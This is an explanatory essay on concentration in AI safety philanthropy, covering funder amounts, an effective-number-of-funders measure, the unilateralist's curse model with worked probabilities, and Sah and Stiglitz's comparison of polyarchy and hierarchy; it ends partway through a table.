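# The case for concentrated AI safety funding: coordination, screening and the unilateralist's curse

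## Who funds AI safety and how concentrated the money is

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm through misuse, accident or the loss of human control over the systems. AI companies and governments do some of this work, and much of the rest happens in nonprofit organisations and universities that depend on donations. Grantmakers, or funders, are the organisations and people who decide which projects receive donated money. In AI safety, one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), decides where most of that money goes.

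Funding concentration is the degree to which one or a few grantmakers control a field's money. Many people in AI safety, including Coefficient's own staff, would like to see more independent funders, who each decide without consulting or deferring to the others. The argument against this is that one funder can compare projects, coordinate its grants and refuse hazardous work. When many funders act alone, it is more likely that one of them will back a harmful project, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

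### What a grant pays for and how it comes about

Grants pay for researchers' salaries, computing time, training courses, policy institutes, conferences, and living costs during a career change. They vary widely in size. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026, has awarded 1,181 "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000 each. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

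Many grants do not begin with an application. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) writes that his team at Coefficient funds outside proposals, renewals for past grantees, and new organisations that the staff think should exist and then find a founder for. Creating new organisations takes far more staff time per dollar than the other two. His team has moved towards it anyway because they now expect powerful AI sooner and good applications have not filled the gaps they see.

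The next step, assessment, can be quick. In Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), the biosecurity grantmaker Chris Bakerlee describes asking a contact whether they had met anyone interesting at a recent event. The contact named a master's graduate in Europe, and after one conversation and a couple of reference checks, Bakerlee recommended several months of full support so that the graduate could leave their job. A proposal for a new research fellowship took a little under two months. Bakerlee tested the applicants' assumptions, asked colleagues about their track record, considered how the programme might do harm, and suggested changes to its structure. His colleague Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, tries to identify early the piece of evidence most likely to change his mind, then gets it, sometimes through a fifteen-minute call to an expert.

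The investigator then writes up the case for whoever can approve it. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute founded by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. To follow up on a grant, the funder agrees with the grantee on what would count as success, watches what happens, and decides whether to renew.

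### Kinds of funder

A foundation gives away its own money. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, supplies most of Coefficient's money. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is a stake in the company that makes ChatGPT, is far richer than Good Ventures. A donor adviser, such as Longview Philanthropy, suggests grants to donors who have little time to investigate them. A pooled fund collects money from several donors and lets its managers choose the grants. The Astralis Foundation runs one, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) is another.

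Manifund, an online funding platform, hosts regrantors, who each receive a budget from a funder and award it at their own discretion. Two of them put a combined $100,000 into a feature film about humanity gradually losing power to AI, and one of the two, Gavin Leech, gave $97,000 of it.

These categories overlap. Coefficient decides on grants for Good Ventures, advises other donors, and runs funds that outsiders can join. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is mostly a procedure in which part-time recommenders assess applications and wealthy donors, chiefly the investor Jaan Tallinn, fund the resulting grants. Lightcone Commons, launched in July 2026, runs a similar procedure for a wider group of donors.

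### The amounts

The most complete public tally is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. The table gives its figures in millions of dollars and combines the four smallest funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
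| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AISTOF | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund, Transformative AI Fund | 7 | 33 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |

Coefficient thus accounts for 72% of the 2025 money and 54% of what Manifund expects for 2026.

Several of these numbers are guesses. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an extrapolation from the "more than $130 million" in AI grants that it was finalising in June. The rows also overlap. Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million. Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient, is also paying for $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and offered about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons.

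Manifund's $1 billion figure for Coefficient Giving matters most, and it fits fairly well with Coefficient's own statements. A Coefficient job advertisement in spring 2026 gave a figure of around $1 billion for AI and biosecurity together, which would have made Manifund's number too high. In May, however, Muehlhauser wrote that he expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone. By September, Coefficient reported being on track to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, not counting biosecurity, with $352 million committed in August alone. If anything, Manifund's estimate is now a little low. However, these are commitments, and some of them pay out over two or three years. Coefficient's public grants database also showed only about $287 million for 2026, because large grants such as the one to Resolution had not yet been added.

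### An effective number of funders

Thirteen names in a list suggest more variety than there is. Economists who study market concentration use a simple correction: take each firm's share of the market, square it, and add up the squares. The inverse of that sum is an "effective number". With shares s₁, s₂ and so on,

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … )

If ten funders each gave a tenth of the money, the squared shares would add up to 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and N would be 1/0.1 = 10. If one funder gave nearly everything, N would be close to 1. Because the shares are squared, large ones affect N much more than small ones.

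For 2025, Coefficient's share of 0.722 contributes 0.522 to the sum of squared shares, Longview's share of 0.106 contributes 0.011, and the other six funders with a figure contribute 0.008 in total. The sum is 0.541, so N, the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration, is 1/0.541 ≈ 1.85. For the 2026 estimates, N is 3.0.

The guesses and overlaps change these results only modestly. Coefficient's own count of its 2025 commitments, $351 million, is lower than Manifund's figure and raises N for that year to 2.0. Moving Moskovitz's contributions to SFF and Lightcone Commons into Coefficient's row lowers N for 2026 from 3.0 to about 2.9. If the OpenAI Foundation gives only the $130 million it has mentioned, N for 2026 is about 2.8.

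The table's bigger limitation is that it has no row for safety teams inside AI laboratories, government programmes or private investment in safety companies. It also leaves out some donors. The Future of Life Institute made grants of about $7 million in 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia has committed computing time that it values at $250 million over five years to safety and security research in Britain. N therefore describes only philanthropic grantmaking. A researcher who could take a job at a laboratory or win a government grant has more options than N reflects, though a small nonprofit that wants to criticise the laboratories may not.

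### The money that has not arrived yet

The number of funders matters in practice mainly because the donors are about to change. The owners of two AI companies have promised sums far larger than anything in the table.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report from November 2026. The company has also put 5% of its shares into the Public Benefit Fund. According to TechCrunch calculations cited in UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, that fund is worth about $80 billion, employees' pledges about $23 billion, and the shares Anthropic will add to match them about $53 billion. Anthropic matches donations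 of shares by longer-serving staff three to one, and those by newer staff one to one.

Little of this money can be spent today. KSL reported that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The money is also not all meant for AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund's first announced commitment was $200 million to study AI's effect on workers, and donors may prefer to fund global health or animal welfare. Still, one percent of the founders' pledge would be $1.1 billion, about what Coefficient expects to commit to AI in a record year.

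The OpenAI Foundation is further along. It has staff and has started approving grants. Its holding was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The holding has probably gained value since. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports a valuation almost 50% higher than in March, though OpenAI has delayed its listing. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the Foundation has pledged $25 billion over the long term to health and "AI resilience", its name for work on AI's risks, and promised at least $1 billion in 2026 across all its programmes. By early December it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several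 hundred million, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元*. It is hard to tell how much of that is for AI safety. At the start of November, Manifund could find no published list of the resilience grants and no way to apply for a grant.

How new money affects concentration depends on who decides how to spend it. Suppose AI safety receives $1 billion a year more than the 2026 estimates. If the donors give it all to Coefficient, the effective number of funders falls from 3.0 to 2.0. If they create one new foundation to spend it, the number rises to 3.8. If a hundred donors give $10 million each and decide separately, the number rises to 7.1.

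The first outcome is plausible. New donors are busy, and Muehlhauser writes that dozens of philanthropists already hope to spend tens of billions of dollars but depend on very few advisers to find and vet opportunities. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* names Coefficient, Longview and Astralis among the organisations best placed to receive the employees' donations. (Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.) But Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said he does not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

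### Money, permission and conversation

The unilateralist's curse depends mainly on how many people can approve a project and how much they talk to each other. The effective number of funders measures only how concentrated the money is. People often conflate these three quantities when they argue about concentration.

The number of donors can differ greatly from the number of people who can approve grants. Two donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, pay for SFF's main round. But Manifund reports that SFF also has around 40 "speculators", who can each approve quick grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Lightcone Commons also invites some people to make immediate grants on their own. Even at Coefficient, a grant needs one investigator and one approver, so many different pairs of people can presumably get one through, although they share a budget and a set of priorities. The OpenAI Foundation's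 AI resilience team is backed by an enormous fortune and has three publicly named members.

Larger requests also have fewer possible funders. Someone who needs $20,000 can try BlueDot, the speculators, Manifund's regrantors and several small funds. Judging by the 2026 budgets in the table, perhaps three funders could provide $160 million, and two of them would have to spend most or all of their budget for the year to do it. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* names Coefficient as its sole initial funder.

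Funders talk to each other a fair amount. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that Coefficient's staff advise over 20 individual donors in the field. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation compare notes on their work against disease, which a former Coefficient manager now leads at the Foundation. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme also left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026.

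But much of what funders know about applicants is never shared. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post, who has sometimes served as an SFF recommender, asked how several well-regarded groups could still be short of money if Coefficient had so much. Muehlhauser answered that a group might want a wider range of donors, fall below Coefficient's bar for additional funding, have found new uses for money since its last grant, or still be waiting in the queue. He added that he had specific reasons to doubt some of SFF's latest grantees, and wondered whether recommenders with more time and context would have made the same choices. Another reader suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which explanation applied to each applicant. Without that information, an SFF recommender may not know whether Coefficient has doubts about a group it hasn't funded or just hasn't reviewed it yet.

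## The unilateralist's curse: the model and its numbers

A harmful project can be funded if one SFF recommender judges it too favourably, even if every other funder who considered it rejected it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem and modelled it mathematically in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" is about science, technology and politics rather than grants. In one of its examples, any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, the twentieth judges that the benefits outweigh the harms, and the temperature falls for everyone. The paper's clearest real case is Australia's rabbits. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin.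 He imported a dozen or two from England in 1859 and reportedly thought a few could do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Other cases are harder to judge. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could set off an explosive chain reaction. At first he decided to tell nobody. Once war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, was a more recent case of the curse.

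A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Issues with centralised grantmaking* applied the same logic to funders and guessed that the risk varies with the cause and the type of project. The model gives a rough idea of how much the risk varies.

### The model

Suppose that N agents can each carry out a project alone, and all of them want to serve the common good. The project has a true value V, which is positive if it would do good on balance and negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows V, but each agent has an estimate, V + d, where d is a random error independent of the other agents' errors. An agent acts if their estimate is above zero, and the project happens if at least one agent acts.

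Now take a harmful project, so that V is negative and −V is the size of the harm. An agent acts only if their error is larger than −V, because only then does the estimate come out positive. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is x or less. One agent then holds back with probability F(−V). Since the errors are independent, all N agents hold back with probability F(−V) multiplied by itself N times, and the probability that at least one of them acts is

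P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Bostrom and colleagues mostly assume that errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The unit of value is therefore the typical size of an error, and a project with V = −1 does about as much harm as the agents typically misjudge by. For that project F(1) = 0.841, so a single agent wrongly goes ahead 15.9% of the time. Two agents both hold back with probability 0.841² = 0.708, which leaves a 29.2% chance that somebody acts. (Bostrom and colleagues write that the probability passes 50% with four agents. The formula gives 49.9%.)

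| True value | 1 agent | 2 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = −0.5 | 30.9% | 52.2% | 77.1% | 84.2% | 97.5% |
| V = −1 | 15.9% | 29.2% | 49.9% | 57.8% | 82.2% |
| V = −2 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 8.8% | 10.9% | 20.6% |
| V = −3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

A harmful project is more likely to go ahead when its harm is small compared with the error in judging it. Five agents will probably let through a project with V = −1, but they will stop one with V = −2 about nine times in ten. Mildly harmful projects also do less damage, so the expected loss (the probability multiplied by the harm) is largest for projects of intermediate harm, at about V = −1 with five agents.

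The ratios in the bottom rows are less reassuring. Going from one agent to five makes a V = −1 project 3.6 times as likely to happen, and a V = −3 project almost exactly five times as likely. The worse the project, the closer the group's risk comes to one agent's risk multiplied by the number of agents. When a project could be catastrophic, five times a very small probability may still matter a great deal.

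For a given number of funders, the chance that a harmful project is approved depends only on the ratio of its harm to the size of their errors. If everyone's errors were half as large, a V = −1 project would have the approval rates in the V = −2 row. At least one of five funders would then approve it 10.9% of the time, less often than a single funder with the original errors would. We can therefore infer little from the number of funders unless we also know how well each of them investigates.

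As N grows, P climbs towards 100%, with one exception. If there is a limit to how badly anyone can misjudge, and the project's harm exceeds that limit, nobody will ever approve it, however many people evaluate it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas describe this exception in an endnote to a 2013 working-paper version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*.

### How unbiased people produce a biased result

The agents in this model are not selfish, and each is as likely to underestimate the project's value as to overestimate it. The bias arises because one agent's approval is enough for the project to go ahead, so the decision depends on the agent with the highest estimate. With five agents, the highest estimate is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true value. With ten, it is 1.54 above.

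In auctions, economists call the same effect the winner's curse. Several firms bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, and each has its own estimate of how much oil is there. The firm with the highest estimate wins and tends to overpay. Unlike the bidders, who want a good purchase for themselves, the agents in Bostrom and colleagues' model want a good outcome for everybody. They are still subject to the curse because it results from errors in their estimates.

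Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, uses the same mathematics to reach a more favorable result for majority votes. If each member of a group is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right more often than any one member, and the advantage grows with the size of the group. In the V = −1 example, each agent judges correctly 84% of the time, and a majority of five judges correctly 97% of the time. The same five people, with the same information, are therefore far more reliable than one person if the project needs the support of three of them, but far less reliable if it needs only one.

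Real agents may also be biased. If they are too optimistic, even one of them will often approve harmful projects, and adding more makes that worse. If they are too pessimistic, having several may partly correct the error, though the 2013 version suggests that this is rare. The curse is milder for projects that people can undo, but someone still has to notice the harm and pay to undo it, and two camps may waste effort reversing each other's work.

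### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which agents in this position should reduce their likelihood of acting alone by enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to follow it.

The agents can share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. When this works, it is the best remedy, because the group then acts on everything its members know. But talking takes time, the agents may not know who the others are, and sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous, as when they are deciding whether to publish a hazardous discovery. People also keep disagreeing after hearing the same facts. Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational agents who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot disagree, but few people expect real disputes to end that way.

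An agent can also correct for the curse on their own, by raising the estimate at which they are willing to act. Bidders in auctions make a similar correction, called bid shading. A sensible bidder for an oil field lowers their bid to reflect what the field is likely to be worth given that everyone else thought it was worth less. An agent should likewise judge a project's value as if their own estimate were the highest, because that is when their decision determines whether the project goes ahead. If everyone else is holding back, they have probably seen evidence against the project.

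How far each agent should raise its threshold depends on the number of agents and the share of projects that are harmful. Bostrom and colleagues calculate it for projects whose true values are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, so that half are harmful. Two agents should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four only on an estimate above about 1. These thresholds are close to the average overshoot of the most optimistic estimate, which is 0.56 with two agents and 1.03 with four. The thresholds would be lower in a field where most proposals were good.

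If four agents each require an estimate of at least 1, the chance that at least one approves a V = −1 project falls from 49.9% to 8.8%. That is lower than the 15.9% for a single agent, and the four also miss fewer good projects, because four independent estimates contain more information than one. This weakens the curse as an argument for having only one funder. But the calculation assumes that every agent knows how many others there are, knows how their errors behave, and can rely on them to use the same threshold. One cautious agent among careless ones achieves little. If one of five agents never acts, the chance that somebody approves the V = −1 project falls only from 57.8% to 49.9%.

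The last approach leaves people's beliefs alone and changes who gets to act on them. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" sums this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that picks one decider removes the bias towards action. In the paper's example, the tallest person able to carry out the project decides and everyone else stays out of it. But such a rule gives no protection if the tallest person judges badly. The paper favours deferring to existing laws and customs where these restrain lone actors, or holding a majority vote. Where a vote is impossible, an agent can imagine one and act only if they think the others would agree.

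American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

Applied to the V = −1 project with five agents, the model gives these results.

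| Rule that the five agents follow | Chance that the project goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 57.8% |
| One designated agent decides | 15.9% |
| Each acts only on an estimate above about 1.1 | 8% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% |
| All pool their estimates and act on the average | 1.3% |

A field with one funder corresponds to the second row, if that funder judges no better than anyone else. This supports the case for concentration, since 15.9% is much better than 57.8%, but the rules that draw on all five judgements do even better. A single funder does best when its staff bring several independent judgements to each grant, or when it investigates more thoroughly than the smaller funders would. If there are several independent funders, they do best by taking each other's doubts into account.

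Voting also requires deciding who votes. Bostrom and colleagues observe that counting only those able to carry out a project may bias the result in its favour, because people who disliked the idea may never have acquired the means. One could argue for including everyone the project affects, and for excluding anyone who would ignore the result if they lost.

### Whether people correct for it

If people raised their thresholds without prompting, the first row of the table would seldom apply. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that rational agents would raise them. It applies a 1998 result by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer about juries to the scientists deciding whether to publish.

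In this version each scientist has only a yes-or-no impression of whether publication would be good. Suppose there are three scientists, each impression is right 75% of the time, and publication is initially as likely to be good as bad. A scientist with a favourable impression reasons that their choice matters only if the other two stay silent. If the other two are following their impressions, their silence means that both impressions are unfavourable. The chance that publication is good is then only 25%, so the scientist should stay silent too. But if everyone reasons this way, everyone stays silent whatever their impression. Silence is then no longer evidence about whether publication is good, and the scientist should go back to trusting their own impression.

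The scientists can escape this circle by randomising. With fifteen scientists, each one who has a favourable impression should publish about 15% of the time. The post's formulas then put the chance of a harmful publication at about 43%, compared with 98.7% if all fifteen simply followed their impressions. Rational randomising therefore lowers the risk a great deal, but the outcome is still bad. The risk is much higher than the 8% in the table above, partly because a scientist with a yes-or-no impression cannot require a stronger one before publishing. A majority vote would reduce it to 1.7%.

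The evidence on whether people reason like this is mixed. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) gives the results of a 1994 experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman, in which people bid for an item whose value only the seller knew. A seller accepts a low bid only when the item isn't worth much, and a careful bidder allows for this in advance. Bidders who fully allowed for it would have bid about 3.00, and bidders who ignored it would have bid 3.56. The average bid was 3.78. In a variant where ignoring this pushes bids down, people bid 0.74 when they should have bid about 1.00. Where ignoring it made no difference, they bid 2.03, almost exactly the right amount. So people handled the rest of the problem but failed to draw a conclusion from the seller's decision.

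Businesses seem to do better than laboratory bidders. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* cites a 2003 study by Kenneth Hendricks and colleagues that found impressively rational bidding by firms in US federal auctions, and a 2000 experiment by Serena Guarnaschelli and colleagues in which individual jurors responded to some of these strategic considerations. But a firm eventually finds out whether its purchase was worth the price, while a grantmaker who funds AI safety research may wait years for a result and still not know whether the research did good or harm. Until somebody tests this, I expect funders to behave more like the laboratory bidders than the firms.

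### When any one agent can block

The model also applies in reverse. When a project needs everyone's agreement, the most pessimistic agent decides. If five agents can each veto a good project with V = +1, all five will approve it with probability 0.841⁵, or 42.2%. They therefore block it 57.8% of the time, which is also how often at least one of them would start the harmful project if each could act alone. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr. The underworld would release him only if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. The United Nations Security Council veto has the same structure, though national interests explain many vetoes better than honest error does.

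MacAskill (2022), in *EA and the current funding situation*, called this the "bureaucrat's curse". William MacAskill is a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of the funding for AI safety. He thought its members were generally too cautious. Someone who asks for feedback on a plan and hears one strong objection may feel irresponsible going ahead, even when most people approve. He had also seen people use unilateralism as an argument against any competition between organisations. These are one insider's impressions, and he does not count cases. But his remedy, to act on the median view rather than the most hopeful or most worried one, follows from the model.

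If a single large funder requires two people to approve each grant independently, it will fund a V = −1 project only 2.5% of the time, but it will also reject a V = +1 project 29% of the time. Each additional required approval lowers the chance of funding a harmful project and raises the chance of rejecting a good one.

### The objection from history

Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle does badly when tested against history. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored the prevailing opinion. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, the US government's secret history of the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them was wrong. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. The 2013 version also mentions Galileo, who by the same principle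 should perhaps have listened to the Church.

Bostrom and colleagues give several answers. People may remember the lone actors who turned out to be right and forget the others. A wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg, since many people would have wanted to see the papers. Past societies may also have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. In the 2013 version of their paper, they warn that if this last answer is right and the pressure to conform remains, removing the curse alone could make things worse.

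Hornbein (2020), in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, thinks the pressure to conform is still strong. He says people defer by reflex, stay loyal to their group, and punish dissenters by withholding money and promotion. He lists lone actors who did great good, including Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who promoted hand-washing, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. He thinks a general principle of conformity would slow progress almost everywhere, and that people who want to stop a project should argue about its specific harms.

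Some of Hornbein's examples do not fit the model. Tubman and the slaveholders wanted different things, whereas the model describes people with different estimates of the same common good. He also lists Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a missile warning as a false alarm in 1983, but Petrov is famous for holding back. Hornbein's point about existing pressures is harder to answer. One of the punishments he names is withholding funding, which is more severe in a field with one dominant funder. He accepts that weapons technology calls for caution, but says that its dangers are widely understood and that well-meaning lone actors are a minor factor there. His argument is weaker for AI safety, because well-meaning people in the field disagree about which projects cause capability acceleration, the faster development of more powerful AI.

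The 2013 version includes another concern that the published paper omits. A norm of conformity helps already capable groups coordinate better, which is bad if the group is a crime cartel or already has too much power. Among funders, a habit of deferring to the consensus could likewise increase the influence of those who already control most of the money.

### Where institutions already contain it

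Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on the game theory behind the paper, accepted its argument but doubted that it matters in most of life. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) points out that societies have built institutions that catch individual mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to find those side effects. Most entrepreneurs overrate their own ideas, but a market economy benefits when they try them. A city that wanted to alter the world's climate would face international negotiations long before it started.

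Armstrong makes exceptions for tail risks, under-regulated areas and new technologies. Tail risks are small chances of extreme harm. Such harm happens too rarely for institutions to learn from it, and with little data, people rely on their own theories and reach very different conclusions. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, where scientists relied on safety reviews designed for ordinary experiments. His example of an under-regulated area is leaded petrol, which went on sale in the 1920s, when governments could not effectively control pollution. New technologies often have no rules at all. He names future AI as an example of all three.

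The tail-risk exception also exposes a weakness in the table of probabilities, which assumes that errors are normally distributed. Very large misjudgements are rare under that assumption, so the chance that at least one of five agents approves a V = −3 project is only 0.7%. If errors instead follow a Laplace distribution, which has more frequent extremes for the same standard deviation, the chance is 3.5%. Nobody knows the true distribution of funders' errors about AI projects, so the low numbers at the bottom of the table are less reliable than those near the top.

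How much a funder's decision matters depends largely on what checks remain after the grant. If a project must still pass an ethics board, a publisher or a regulator, as with the malaria drug, the funder's approval is one of several it needs. But if funding is the last barrier to carrying out a hazardous idea, the funder is in the position that worried Armstrong.

### The assumptions that matter most

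The formula's results depend heavily on the assumption that agents' errors are independent. Funders read the same reports, know the same people and often share a theory of how AI will develop, so their errors will be correlated. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.5, at least one of five agents approves a V = −1 project about 41% of the time, instead of 58%. With perfect correlation, they all make the same decision, and the figure drops to the single agent's 15.9%. Correlation also weakens the remedies, since voting cannot correct a mistake that everybody shares. A commenter on Hornbein's post therefore suggested that people should form their views independently but combine them before doing anything important.

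The assumption that funders share values matters almost as much. When funders want different things, one may judge a project correctly by its own values and still back something the others consider harmful. More funders will still mean more projects that somebody objects to, but whether that is too many depends on whose values one applies. The model also assumes that a project's value does not depend on who carries it out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the term "unilateralist's curse" to companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do, where each company hurries because it trusts itself more than its rivals. That is a different problem, because the companies all think it matters a great deal who builds it.

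Finally, the model assumes that a project either happens or does not, and that one agent can make it happen. But grants vary in size, and some projects are too expensive for one funder. If a project needs two of five funders, the chance that it goes ahead when V = −1 falls from 57.8% to 18.1%, not far above the risk with a single decider. If it needs three, the effect is the same as a majority vote. The formula therefore fits cheap projects best, such as the film about AI that one Manifund regrantor paid for almost alone. It also fits expensive projects when a single funder can cover the full cost, but few funders can, so N is small.

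## What changes when any one funder can say yes

The unilateralist's curse concerns projects that are harmful from the start, but funders don't know in advance which projects those are. Many of the proposals they receive are good, and an extra funder who might back a bad project might also back a good one that everyone else turned down.

In April 2022, Stefan Schubert raised the curse in the comments on *Issues with centralised grantmaking*, a post in which MathiasKB had argued that a dozen people giving away hundreds of millions of dollars would have many blind spots. Michael Plant answered that the curse is "just a pro tanto reason" against dispersed funding, meaning one that counts but can be outweighed. He weighed it against the good projects that centralised funders miss, and did not think it obvious which problem was larger. Schubert agreed, and said he had mentioned the curse because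 the post had not.

Plant was weighing errors of commission, where a funder backs a project it should have refused, against errors of omission, where it refuses one it should have backed. In the 1980s, two economists had worked out how to compare them.

### Approval by either or by both

Suppose there are 1,000 proposals, 900 good and 100 bad. Each funder approves 60% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, and the funders make mistakes independently. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI safety.

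One funder backs 540 good projects and 10 bad ones. If there is a second funder and either can approve a project, a good project goes unfunded only when both refuse it. That happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so 84% of the good projects, or 756, go ahead, along with 19 bad ones. If both funders must approve, only 324 good projects and 1 bad one go ahead.

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1984) called the first arrangement a polyarchy and the second a hierarchy. They were comparing whole economies. In a market, an inventor whom one firm turns away can try another, whereas an idea that a central planning agency rejects stays unused. They showed that a polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones than a hierarchy, wherever one draws the line between good and bad, so it makes more errors of commission and fewer of omission.

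Neither rule is better in general. A year later, Sah and Stiglitz, in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, gave a simple way to choose between them by looking at the projects on which the two judges disagree. In the example, the judges disagree about 432 good projects and 18 bad ones, a ratio of 24 to 1. If a bad project does less than 24 times as much harm as a good one does good, the disputed projects are worth funding as a group, and one approval should be enough. If it does more harm than that, each project should need both approvals.

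A field with a single funder is neither a polyarchy nor a hierarchy. If that funder is one judge, its results fall exactly halfway between the two, since 540 is the average of 756 and 324, and 10 is the average of 19 and 1. One judge therefore can't do better than both alternatives, unless a second evaluation costs enough to change which is best. Adding a second funder does more good than adding a second check if bad projects are mild, but less if they are terrible.

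Large funders usually have more than one judge. Coefficient Giving's investigator and approver form a small hierarchy, if the approver judges the case afresh. A funder can also be a committee. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) defines a committee by its size and the number of approvals it requires. A committee of five that funds whatever any two members approve would fund 91% of the good projects in the example and 8% of the bad. That is better than the single judge on both counts, but five people have to read every proposal.

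Sah and Stiglitz also combine the two forms in what they call a polyarchy of hierarchies. Three funders that each require two independent approvals would together back 74% of good projects and 3% of bad ones. A field can therefore have several funders and still be stricter than a single judge if each funder is strict enough.

A single funder can try to imitate many by letting its staff approve grants independently, but Sah and Stiglitz think it is misleading to conclude that concentration therefore has no drawbacks. Managers who have the right to intervene are also obliged to do so when something looks wrong, and they need to gather information to do it. The imitation works only if the funder firmly commits not to intervene. A funder comes close to that when it gives a regrantor a budget and doesn't interfere with its choices.

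### What each extra funder adds

From here on, one approval is enough. Suppose n funders already exist. The next one changes the outcome only for projects that all n have refused. All of them refuse a good project with probability 0.4ⁿ and a bad one with probability 0.9ⁿ. If a good project is worth 1 and a bad one does harm H, the next funder adds, per proposal,

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4ⁿ − 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ × H

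The new funder breaks even when this is zero, which happens at

H = 54 × (4/9)ⁿ

For a second funder, n is 1 and the break-even harm is again 24. The table gives the results for 1,000 proposals.

| Number of funders | Good projects backed | Bad projects backed | Good projects added by the last funder | Bad projects added by the last funder | Break-even harm for the last funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
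| 1 | 540 | 10 | 540 | 10 | 54 |
| 2 | 756 | 19 | 216 | 9 | 24 |
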